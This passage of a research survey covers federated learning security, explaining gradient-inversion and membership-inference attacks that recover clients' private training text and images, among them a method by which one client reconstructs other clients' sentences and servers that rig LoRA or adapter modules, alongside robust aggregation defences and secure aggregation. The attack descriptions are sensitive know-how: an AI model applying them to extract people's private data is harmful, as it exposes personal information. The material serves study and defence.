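
Membership inference requires the attacker to have a record to test. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) consider gradient inversion especially dangerous because the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the examples.

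A curious server can attempt membership inference by checking each client's update for signs that a particular sample was used in training. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) defines its task as deciding whether a given client used a given sample in the current round. Clients can attempt membership inference too, as Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Find a Scapegoat*. A passive attacker only queries the model and relies on its tendency to be more accurate and confident on examples it was trained on.

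In the active attack by Mo and colleagues, malicious clients train on the target record with a wrong label, which increases the model's error on it. If an honest client is training on the same record with the right label, its updates bring the error back down, so a drop in error suggests that an honest client has the record. The attackers mix in gradients from correctly labelled examples to keep their updates from pointing in an unusual direction. The attack got past every robust aggregation rule the team tested. In its stronger version, though, the attacker could see the honest clients' updates, which an ordinary client cannot.

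### Early reconstructions of images

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace gradient inversion to work by Zhu, Liu and Han in 2019. That attack starts with random noise in place of the client's image. It computes the gradient the noise would produce, compares this with the client's gradient, and adjusts the noise to make the two more alike. After many repetitions, the noise may come to resemble the original image. The attacker is looking for

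$$\min_x \; d\big(\nabla L(x),\, g\big)$$

where $x$ is the guessed image, $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient it would produce, $g$ is the gradient the client sent, and $d$ measures the difference between the two.

The first public version worked on small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues reconstructed larger images from ResNets, a widely used family of image models. Their method also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because natural images are mostly smooth. Other researchers soon extended inversion to larger batches and to updates from several steps of local training.

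Text was harder to recover than images because a token (a word or piece of a word) is either right or wrong, while a nearly correct pixel still looks fine. An attacker also cannot adjust one word gradually into another. Later text attacks were designed for a server that could read each client's gradient separately.

### How one client can recover other clients' sentences

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary client can recover other clients' sentences from the shared model alone. The client follows the protocol and sends an honest update, so the server cannot detect the attack from the client's behaviour.

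The attacker first subtracts its own contribution from the change in the model, as any client can. Each of $c$ clients computes one gradient from the current weights $\theta_t$. The server averages these gradients to get $G$ and sends out the new weights $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attacker has both versions of the model, so it can calculate $G = (\theta_t - \theta_{t+1})/\eta$. If its own gradient was $g$, the average gradient of the other clients is

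$$R = \frac{cG - g}{c - 1}$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and one weight goes from 2.00 to 1.97 in a round with four clients. Then $G$ is 0.3. The table shows what the attacker learns from this round and from one with only two clients:

| Clients | Attacker's gradient ($g$) | Other clients' gradients | Average ($G$) | What the attacker calculates ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 | 0.3 | (4 × 0.3 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.2 |
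| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 | (2 × 0.25 − 0.6) / 1 = −0.1 |

With two clients, the result is the other client's exact gradient, so the attacker knows as much as a server that reads individual updates.

The attacker then looks for sentences in $R$ by repeating four steps:

1. **List the tokens.** A language model stores a row of numbers for each token. In models with separate tables for input and output, a sentence changes only the input rows of the tokens it contains, so the rows with a non-zero gradient show which tokens the clients used. In one test, this identified 866 of 921 tokens, with no false ones.
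2. **Build candidate sentences.** The attacker extends partial sentences one token at a time. It favours tokens that fit the gradient and that the language model considers likely to come next.
3. **Check the candidates.** The attacker computes the gradient each candidate would have produced. A real training sentence should appear in $R$ at about the same strength for each of its tokens, so the attacker accepts a candidate if at least three tokens agree and one of them is near the end.
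4. **Subtract what it has found.** The attacker removes the accepted sentences' gradients and searches again:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_0 - \sum_{x} \beta_x \nabla L(x)$$

Here $R_0$ is the original value of $R$, the sum covers every sentence $x$ recovered so far, and $\beta_x$ is how strongly that sentence appears in $R_0$. The process ends when a search finds no new sentences.

Subtraction helps because the gradients of many sentences overlap, and removing some makes the rest easier to distinguish. In a test with 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens from four other clients, the first search recovered 51 sentences. Seven more rounds of subtraction and searching on the same model update recovered another 49, for a total of 100 (78.1%), with no false sentences.

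Across all their tests, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from aggregates with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token internally. This dimension was an important limit for DAGER, a leading attack from 2024. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) explains that DAGER tests whether a candidate token lies in the space spanned by the gradient. In a model with three dimensions, two tokens span a plane, and most wrong candidates lie outside it. Three tokens can span the whole space, so every candidate passes the test. Shrikanth and colleagues avoid this test and use a wider part of the network, where the limit depends on the number of different tokens instead of the total.

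None of the three earlier attacks tested recovered a single sentence exactly, but this comparison understates what DAGER can recover. DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, so even an otherwise perfect reconstruction counted as a failure.

The recovered text included names, a street address and telephone numbers from the Enron emails, a public research collection. On small models, tests with up to 1,024 tokens took between 34 seconds and about 19 minutes.

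### Conditions and defences in the client-side attack

The attack assumes full fine-tuning, in which clients train all of the model's weights. The attacker must also know the number of clients and the learning rate, and have the model from before and after the round. A phone that joins only once may never receive the later version.

The method's derivation assumes that each client sends one raw gradient per round, whereas clients in ordinary FedAvg take many local steps. Shrikanth and colleagues still report the same recovery in 20 FedAvg settings with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. This is surprising because each local step changes the weights at which the client computes its next gradient. If the weights barely moved during local training, the total update would still resemble one large gradient, but the result may not hold when local training changes the model substantially.

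The full attack also depends on the model's design. It works on Pythia and GPT-J, whose layers run two of their main operations in parallel. Against GPT-2, which lacks this design, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were correct, and it found none in the largest test. Longer text also caused errors. With a 96-token limit, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong, so the 100% precision in the paper's abstract does not apply to every setting.

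The team tested several changes to training on the same 128 sentences:

| Change | Sentences recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Weighting clients by amount of data | 101 |
| Clipping, which limits the size of gradients | 100 |
| Adding random noise, at every level tested | 0 |
| FedAdam, a different rule for updating the shared model | 0 |

Clipping probably fails to stop the attack because it shrinks a gradient without changing its direction, and the attack estimates each sentence's strength anyway. FedAdam rescales the change to each weight separately. In the first round, this makes most of the changes nearly the same size and hides the differences the attack relies on. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed. Secure aggregation alone would not stop the attack, because the attacker does not need an individual update.

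### Newer attacks by the server

TIGER, an attack in which a curious server reads individual updates, makes the noise result less reassuring. Kalikman and colleagues replaced DAGER's pass-or-fail test with a gradual one. The attacker starts with arbitrary values for each token and moves them closer to the space spanned by the gradient, so a little noise does not rule out the right answer. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while TIGER scored more than 70% on a measure of word overlap with the original text. Noise that prevents exact recovery can leave much of a sentence readable. *SOMP* (2026), another server-side attack, improved most on earlier methods when sequences were long and batches were large.

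Many federations now train only a small part of a language model to save computing power and traffic. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, clients leave the original weights unchanged and train two narrow matrices whose product is added to them. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, matrices of rank 8 contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so the updates give an attacker less information. Sami and colleagues note that LoRA ranks usually range from 1 to 64, and that the DAGER attack works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank. At rank 16, a 20-token sentence would be too long.

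A malicious server can get around that limit. In the attack by Sami and colleagues, the server alters a pretrained model before sending it to clients, so that each column of a LoRA matrix collects one token from a chosen position. Different layers collect different tokens, so the total can exceed the rank. The altered model may learn its task badly, but the team argues that users may not notice because phones often train overnight.

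Participants can also train a small part of the model by inserting adapters, small modules that compress and then expand the data passing through them. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed that a server following the protocol could recover text almost perfectly from adapter gradients in batches of up to 128. The attack first finds which words the client used, then assembles them into sentences that fit both the gradient and the rules of language. It does not apply directly to other methods, such as LoRA. As a defense, noise based on differential privacy worked better in their tests than deleting part of the gradient, but it seriously harmed the model.

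For images, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. LoRA gradients contain little information about where each patch belongs, so reconstructions often come out jumbled. The server in their attack adds trainable weights that record position to every layer but the first. It also uses an image generator trained on similar pictures to steer the result towards realistic images. The table gives the similarity between the reconstructions and the originals, where 1 means identical:

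| What the client sends | Without the added weights | With the added weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for one image | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Gradient for one image, clipped | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Gradient for one image, with strong noise | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gradient for four images | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Update from 16 images after 2–8 local steps | 0.07–0.08 | 0.22–0.24 |

Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because it openly chooses the model's design and then follows the protocol. Clients would have little reason to object to the added weights, since they also improve the model's accuracy. But a server is hardly passive if it chooses a design because the design leaks more information.

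### When recovery fails

Fear of gradient inversion has affected a real project, a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the national privacy regulator concluded that the providers' model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project was not extended. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that projects assess the risks properly.

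The same team then tested how well a curious server could reconstruct images from modern models. They gave the attacker highly favourable conditions, including a gradient from a single image and knowledge of its label. Only one of the five image classifiers, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and its reconstruction became noise when the batch contained two images. Three object-detection models also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the normal way.

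To test whether their search method was at fault, the team started the attack from a partly scrambled copy of the correct image. With the resistant models, the reconstruction was only about as good as that copy, which suggests that the gradients themselves contained too little usable information. Even a small design change, reordering the operations inside an 18-layer network, was enough to make a vulnerable model resistant.

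One attack recovers 128 photographs while another fails with two, mainly because they target different models. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attacked networks whose first layer let them recover images by exact division, while Valadi and colleagues had to guess images and compare gradients. Valadi and colleagues' negative results are also limited, because they tried only one target image per setting and did not give the attacker an image generator. They warn that small networks for medical scans often resemble the designs they found vulnerable.

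Many local steps make inversion harder because the server sees only their total. If a weight changes by +0.3 and then by −0.1, the client reports +0.2, which could equally have come from two steps of +0.1. An attacker can simulate the local training, but *NL-SME* (2025) points out that this takes more computation as the number of steps grows, and proposes a method that avoids replaying them. The Adam optimiser, common in language-model training, also makes inversion harder because each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one.

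For an attacker who sees only the aggregate update, the total amount of text matters more than how many clients supplied it. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 43.2% of 512 sentences of at most 8 tokens when 64 clients had 8 sentences each, and 40.8% when 4 clients had 128 each. When sentences had up to 16 tokens, the attack recovered only 8.2% to 14.8% of 512, depending on the type of text.

Zhao and colleagues put a typical round at 5–10 organisations or 100–1,000 devices. Suppose each participant contributes one gradient from 32 sentences of 16 tokens, and the model's hidden dimension is 768. In a round of five organisations, an attacker at one of them would be trying to recover 2,048 tokens from the other four, or 2.7 times the hidden dimension. This matches the test in which the attack recovered 100 of 128 sentences. In a round of 1,000 phones, the other participants' data would total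 about 511,000 tokens, or 666 times the hidden dimension. The attack's success had already fallen towards zero in tests with far fewer tokens.

A large round gives no such protection against a server that reads updates one at a time, and a malicious server can sometimes also get around aggregation. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that sends clients a rigged adapter in which each training example changes its own neuron. Each neuron changes at most once, so multiple local steps and the Adam optimiser do not mix the examples together. The server recovered 59–79% of the examples with most of their meaning intact, even though secure aggregation hid the individual updates. It needed public text similar to the clients' data to design the adapter.

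## How well can the server filter out malicious updates?

A server that can read each client's update can use robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of abnormal updates. These rules work without information about which clients are honest, so each relies on an assumption, usually that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble each other. Most of these rules conflict with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates.

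Suppose five equally weighted clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20 for one weight. The four honest updates average 1.05, but the average of all five is −3.16, so the weight moves the wrong way. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighting of the clients solves this. If client $i$ sends $\Delta_i$ and has weight $\lambda_i$, a malicious client $n$ that knows the other updates can force any result $U$ by sending

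$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big)$$

In the example, each $\lambda_i$ is 1/5. To get −3.16, the attacker sends 5 × (−3.16) − 4.2 = −20.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. For weight $j$, the new update is

$$\Delta[j] = \text{median}(\Delta_1[j], \dots, \Delta_n[j])$$

The trimmed mean sorts the values for each weight, discards the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest, and averages the rest:

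$$\Delta[j] = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} \Delta_{(i)}[j]$$

Here $\Delta_{(i)}[j]$ is the $i$-th smallest value. In the example, the median is 1.0. With $k=1$, the trimmed mean discards −20 and 1.2 and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which also gives 1.0. Both rules work only if most participants are honest, and $k$ must be at least the number of attackers.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these rules can be when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. If each of $n$ clients holds $s$ examples and a fraction $\alpha$ of clients is malicious, the trimmed mean's error is roughly proportional to

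$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

The first term is the attackers' effect and the second is chance error. With 100 examples per client and 10% of clients malicious, the first term is 0.01. The second is also 0.01 with 100 clients, but falls to 0.001 with 10,000. Recruiting more clients therefore reduces chance error but not the damage from a fixed percentage of attackers. The team proved that no rule can do fundamentally better on the simple, bowl-shaped (strongly convex) problems it studied.

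That formula leaves out the number of weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions about honest updates, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of that number. The image network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 weights, which gives a square root of about 1,290. This is a worst case, but it helps explain how small shifts in many weights can add up to serious damage.

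### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and adopts the one closest to its neighbours. If the server expects at most $f$ malicious clients, each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The lowest score wins. In the example, with $f=1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and −20 scores about 878. Krum breaks the tie by client number and picks 1.0.

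Limiting the score to near neighbours prevents a simple attack. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, one attacker sends −20, and a second sends −2.42, the average of all seven updates. A rule that added up the squared distances to every other update would choose −2.42, because the average minimises that sum. Krum compares each update with only its three nearest neighbours, so it chooses an honest update by a wide margin.

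Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$ and honest updates that vary little compared with the size of the true gradient. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Larger training batches reduce that distance, but the gradient itself usually shrinks as training nears its end, which makes the condition harder to meet.

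Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of using one. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then trims extreme values for each weight, but it needs at least $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version of Krum that discards only the $f$ farthest updates and tolerates any minority of attackers. Its guarantee weakens as the number of attackers grows. With 20 clients in total, the bound on the squared error, relative to the variation among honest updates, rises from 8 when four are attackers to 33 when nine are.

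### Clipping

Norm clipping limits the size of each update but keeps its direction. With a limit of $M$, the server computes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1, \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M)}$$

If $M$ is 1.5, the update of −20 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.54. The weight now moves in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should. Norm clipping still includes attackers' updates, but if 1% of equally weighted clients are malicious, together they can add at most $0.01M$ to the average.

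Centered clipping instead limits how far each update can be from a reference point, such as the previous round's combined update. If the reference is 1.0 and the limit is 0.3, the malicious client's update is clipped to 0.3 below the reference, and the new combined result is 0.98. The method depends on a good reference point.

### Comparison with trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that filters fail because the server has no update that it knows to be honest. In their method, the server collects a small clean dataset, often about 100 examples, and trains on it in every round to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score depends on how closely its update points in the same direction:

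$$T_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them by trust score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i} \sum_i T_i \, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert} \, \Delta_i$$

If the server's update in the running example is 1.0, the honest clients score 1, the malicious client scores 0, and the result is 1.0.

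When a model has more than one weight, an attacker can send an update that partly matches the server's. Suppose the server's update for two weights is (1, 0). An honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a score of 0.8. An attacker sends (3, −4), which the server shrinks to (0.6, −0.8) and gives a score of 0.6. The weighted average is (0.71, 0), so the attacker has cancelled the honest client's change to the second weight.

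Even so, FLTrust did well against attacks that Cao and colleagues designed to defeat it. With 60% of clients malicious, a digit-recognition model trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4%, the same as one trained with FedAvg and no attack. The method can work without an honest majority, but the server needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. A company can pay people to label digits, but a representative sample of private messages or cases of rare diseases is harder to obtain. A server that had plenty of such data would also have less need for federated learning.

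### Clustering with added noise

FLAME, a defence against backdoors, combines three steps. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server groups updates by direction and keeps the main group, clips those updates to the median size $S$, and adds random noise to the combined model. The noise has standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

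where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are settings borrowed from differential privacy. Smaller values mean more noise. In the example, clustering removes −20, the median size is 1.1, and clipping reduces 1.2 to 1.1. The average before noise is 1.025. The noise should wipe out weak traces of a backdoor that get past the first two steps, but too much of it also harms the model.

Other clustering methods make different assumptions about attackers. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates have been unusually similar over many rounds, because fake clients run by one person tend to behave alike. Krum would favour those same clients because their updates are close together.

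### Assumptions and costs

The table uses the five updates above. The costs are for $n$ clients and a model with $d$ weights.

| Method | Result | Malicious clients it can tolerate | Computing cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.16 | None | $dn$ |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | $dn$ |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | Fewer than half, and at most $k$ | $dn \log n$ |
| Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than $n/2 - 1$, with a known upper limit | $dn^2$ |
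| Norm clipping | 0.54 | Fewer than half | $dn$ |
| FLTrust | 1.0 | No fixed limit, but needs clean data | $dn$, plus training on the server |
| FLAME | 1.025 before noise | Fewer than half | $dn^2$ |

Because the number of pairs grows with $n^2$, Krum would have to compare about 21 million pairs of updates in a round of 6,500 phones. In Zhang and colleagues' timing tests with a small network, most rules based on simple statistics took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long. DeepSight, which examines each client's model and tests it on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long.

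### Attackers who stay within the normal spread

If the malicious client in the example sends 0.9 instead of −20, the median and the trimmed mean are still 1.0, but the plain average is 1.02, which is closer to the honest average of 1.05. This helps explain why plain averaging outperformed the robust rules in Baruch and colleagues' test.

The error here is small because the honest clients nearly agree. Suppose instead that they send −1.0, 0.2, 1.8 and 3.2, which also average 1.05. If the attacker sends any value below −1.0, the median falls to 0.2 and the trimmed mean to 0.33.

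*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also found that plain averaging collapsed under several attacks but was competitive against Baruch and colleagues' attack. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan each worked in some settings and failed in others.

A defence called DnC (divide-and-conquer) looks for a pattern across many weights. It takes a random sample of the weights, finds the direction in which the updates differ most, and removes the updates that lie farthest along it. This can expose attackers who make small, coordinated changes to many weights, but the server has to estimate how many attackers there are.

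Fenaux and colleagues argue that no filter can block every malicious update, because any filter that allows the model to learn must also accept some sufficiently small malicious change. Their three best combinations of filtering and further training used Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics as the filter. For the further training, they adapted a method that starts with large steps. These steps often destroyed the weights of federated models until the team limited the size of the gradients.

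### Honest clients who look abnormal

Suppose the fifth client in the example is an honest rural hospital that sends −2 because its patients differ from the others'. The average is 0.44, but the median is 1.0, the same as when the fifth client was malicious, because the rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured this effect in three medical federations with four to six hospitals or regions each. In a heart-disease task with no attackers, the median cut the influence of a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients to about half of an equal share. In a skin-lesion task, the largest centre sent the most unusual updates, so the median instead halved that centre's influence and increased the smallest centre's.

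This can make a model worse even if nobody attacks. On the skin-lesion task, accuracy averaged across lesion types was 49.6% when the server took an unweighted average of the updates, 44.3% when it took the median and 23.2% when it used Krum. On a breast-cancer task, Krum chose the update from the smallest region, which had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had chosen each region equally often. The model's score for ranking patients by survival fell from 82.0 to 69.0.

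Bucketing is meant to reduce the problem. The server shuffles the clients into small groups, averages the updates within each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. The averages vary less than individual updates, but one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. The server therefore needs many more groups than attackers. If one of four hospitals is malicious, groups of two leave only two averages, one of them corrupted.

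### A benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, using two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table shows averages for some of the defences. The accuracy columns show the model's accuracy under attacks that manipulate updates to ruin it. The success columns show how often backdoors and other targeted attacks succeeded, so lower numbers are better.

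| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
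| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

FLTrust preserved accuracy best, and FLAME was the most dependable defence against targeted attacks. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded least often against Multi-Krum, but Multi-Krum preserved accuracy on MNIST less well than plain averaging. Bucketing was the worst defence in the table on every measure, although its designers intended it for non-IID data.

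Non-IID data made protection much harder. Against attacks meant to ruin the model, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80%, while the next-best defences averaged about 66%. But FLTrust had an advantage because the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

The share of attackers also mattered. When the team raised it from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC, 20% with FLAME and 35% with Krum. Krum's drop is unsurprising, because 24 attackers among 50 clients is just more than it can tolerate. Against targeted attacks, FLAME held up best, while FLTrust and DnC deteriorated most.

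The benchmark covers only small images and small federations in which every client takes part in every round, so it provides little evidence about phones or language models. FoolsGold and DeepSight also failed to run in some CIFAR-10 tests because their settings did not suit the task, so their results may partly reflect poor tuning.

### Four to six hospitals

Malkani's 2026 tests change the ranking for small federations. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven, so neither offers its usual guarantee with four hospitals. If two of the four are attackers, none of the robust rules offers its usual guarantee.

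Giving hospitals more weight for having more data can also let one hospital determine the result. A weighted median sorts the values and picks the one at which the running total of the weights reaches half of the overall total. In the skin-lesion task, the largest centre held 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median always equalled its update. The other centres had no influence, so if the largest centre were malicious, it would control the model.

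Malkani also separated the damage done by the attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data by repeating each test without the malicious hospital. The table shows the results when the largest skin-lesion centre attacked. Losses are in percentage points, and the last column is the starting accuracy minus these losses.

| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | Lost with the honest data | Lost to the attack | Accuracy left |
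|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by data | 54.8% | 15.9 | 17.6 | 21.3% |
| Median, unweighted | 44.3% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 33.0% |
| Median, weighted by data | 48.9% | 11.4 | 25.1 | 12.4% |
| Centered clipping, unweighted | 49.4% | 10.4 | 2.9 | 36.1% |
| Centered clipping, weighted by data | 54.6% | 15.6 | 16.1 | 22.9% |

Unweighted centered clipping gave the best overall balance across the three tasks, although it was only average in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, with an accuracy under attack of 66.8% on MNIST and 61.9% on CIFAR-10. No rule can replace the data of a large hospital that turns malicious. With one attacker among the four heart-disease hospitals, the unweighted robust rules ended at 64.1% to 65.0%, about the same as an unweighted average (64.3%).

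Malkani's results show that a rule that works with 50 equal clients may be a poor choice for a few unequal hospitals. Malkani used simple linear models and did not test FLTrust or FLAME, so the results do not show that centered clipping beats either method.

### Faults in how researchers test defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers that propose or study defences and found six common faults. They then repeated some experiments without those faults.

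| Fault | Share of papers | What the new tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data, especially MNIST | About 30% | Under attack, accuracy with the trimmed mean fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on other images |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% | On clothing images, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as clients' data became less alike |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | An attack that had cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% cut it only from 98% to 96% with FedAvg |
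| No test with very many clients | 76% | With hundreds of thousands of clients, a small share of attackers had no effect on plain averaging |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | An attack designed for one detector evaded it at least partly in nearly every test |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | Performance varied widely from client to client |

Of these faults, easy data and simple attacks make the defence look stronger than it is, but a slow algorithm can make it look weaker because it gives the attacker more rounds to do damage.

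FLDetector, in the fifth row, predicts each client's next update from its past behaviour and removes clients that deviate. Khan and colleagues' attackers added a change small enough to stay near the prediction. The method also needs clients that take part regularly, so it doesn't suit phones.

The large-scale test trained a language model on posts by roughly 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers' questions. With plain averaging, an attack meant to ruin the model had no effect when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. Since 2% is about 6,000 clients, an operator of a very large federation may have little need for robust aggregation against this kind of attack. The result does not extend to backdoors, which needed a far smaller share of malicious clients in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment.

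A defence can also look good because the test gives it information that a real server would lack. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) retested trust-based defences for network intrusion detection, keeping the server's clean data separate from the clients' data and using an attacker that adapted to the defence. A method that compares the models' internal representations of data was more accurate and stable than FLTrust when many updates were malicious and the data were strongly non-IID. But they found that knowing the backdoor's trigger, rather than comparing representations, suppressed the backdoor.

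Vertical federations need other defences because the partners' updates are not comparable, so the server cannot take their median. Zhao and colleagues found that no defence against backdoors in these systems worked consistently across datasets. Even when a defence blocked the attacker's chosen answer, the model often failed to give the right one. For some target classes, the attack succeeded more often with a defence than without one.

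## Can updates be kept secret without hiding malicious ones?

A filter for malicious updates has to read each client's update, and so does a server attempting gradient inversion. Several techniques stop the server from reading individual updates or limit what the results reveal, but most of them also make malicious updates harder to find.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any of them separately. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, introduced a protocol that many later systems build on. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. With three clients and a single weight, this gives:

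| Client | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +10 | +7 | | 20 |
| B | 5 | −10 | | +2 | −3 |
| C | 4 | | −7 | −2 | −5 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 12, but not that they were 3, 5 and 4.

If C is malicious and replaces its 4 with −100, it sends −109, and the total becomes −92. The −109 stands out only because the masks in this example are small. In the real protocol, masks are random numbers from the whole permitted range, and values that leave the range wrap around to the other end, so every masked number looks random whether or not the update is honest.

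The server can still detect that a total of −92 is absurd and repeat the round with other clients, but it cannot identify which client was responsible. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that smaller manipulations, such as doubling an update, are hard to detect. If C sent 8 instead of 4, the total would be 16, which looks ordinary.

A mask has as many numbers as the update, so sending one to every other client would take far too much data. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed, and both expand it into the same mask.

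### Dropouts, costs and what the sum reveals

If B loses its connection after the clients have agreed on their masks, the server receives 20 from A and −5 from C. These add up to 15 instead of 7, because the masks that A and C share with B no longer cancel. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the other clients. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The server collects enough pieces of B's key from the remaining clients, works out B's masks and corrects the total: 15 − 10 + 2 = 7.

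This creates a new problem if B was only slow. When its −3 arrives, the server already knows B's shared masks and can calculate −3 + 10 − 2 = 5, which is B's update. Each client therefore also adds a private mask. If B's is 6, B sends 3 instead of −3, and the same calculation gives 11. For each client, the others will help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both. The clients also sign a common list of who is still present, which stops a dishonest server from telling some of them that B has left and others that B has stayed.

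In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, the server needed 4.9 seconds when no clients dropped out, 181 seconds when 10% did and 414 seconds when 30% did. The time rises because the server has to regenerate every mask that a missing client shared with a remaining one, which means 90,000 masks when 100 clients are missing and 900 remain. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this step as a major bottleneck and avoids it by having the server reconstruct one combined mask for all the remaining clients. The extra traffic is more modest. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, a client transferred 1.73 times as much data as it would have without masks.

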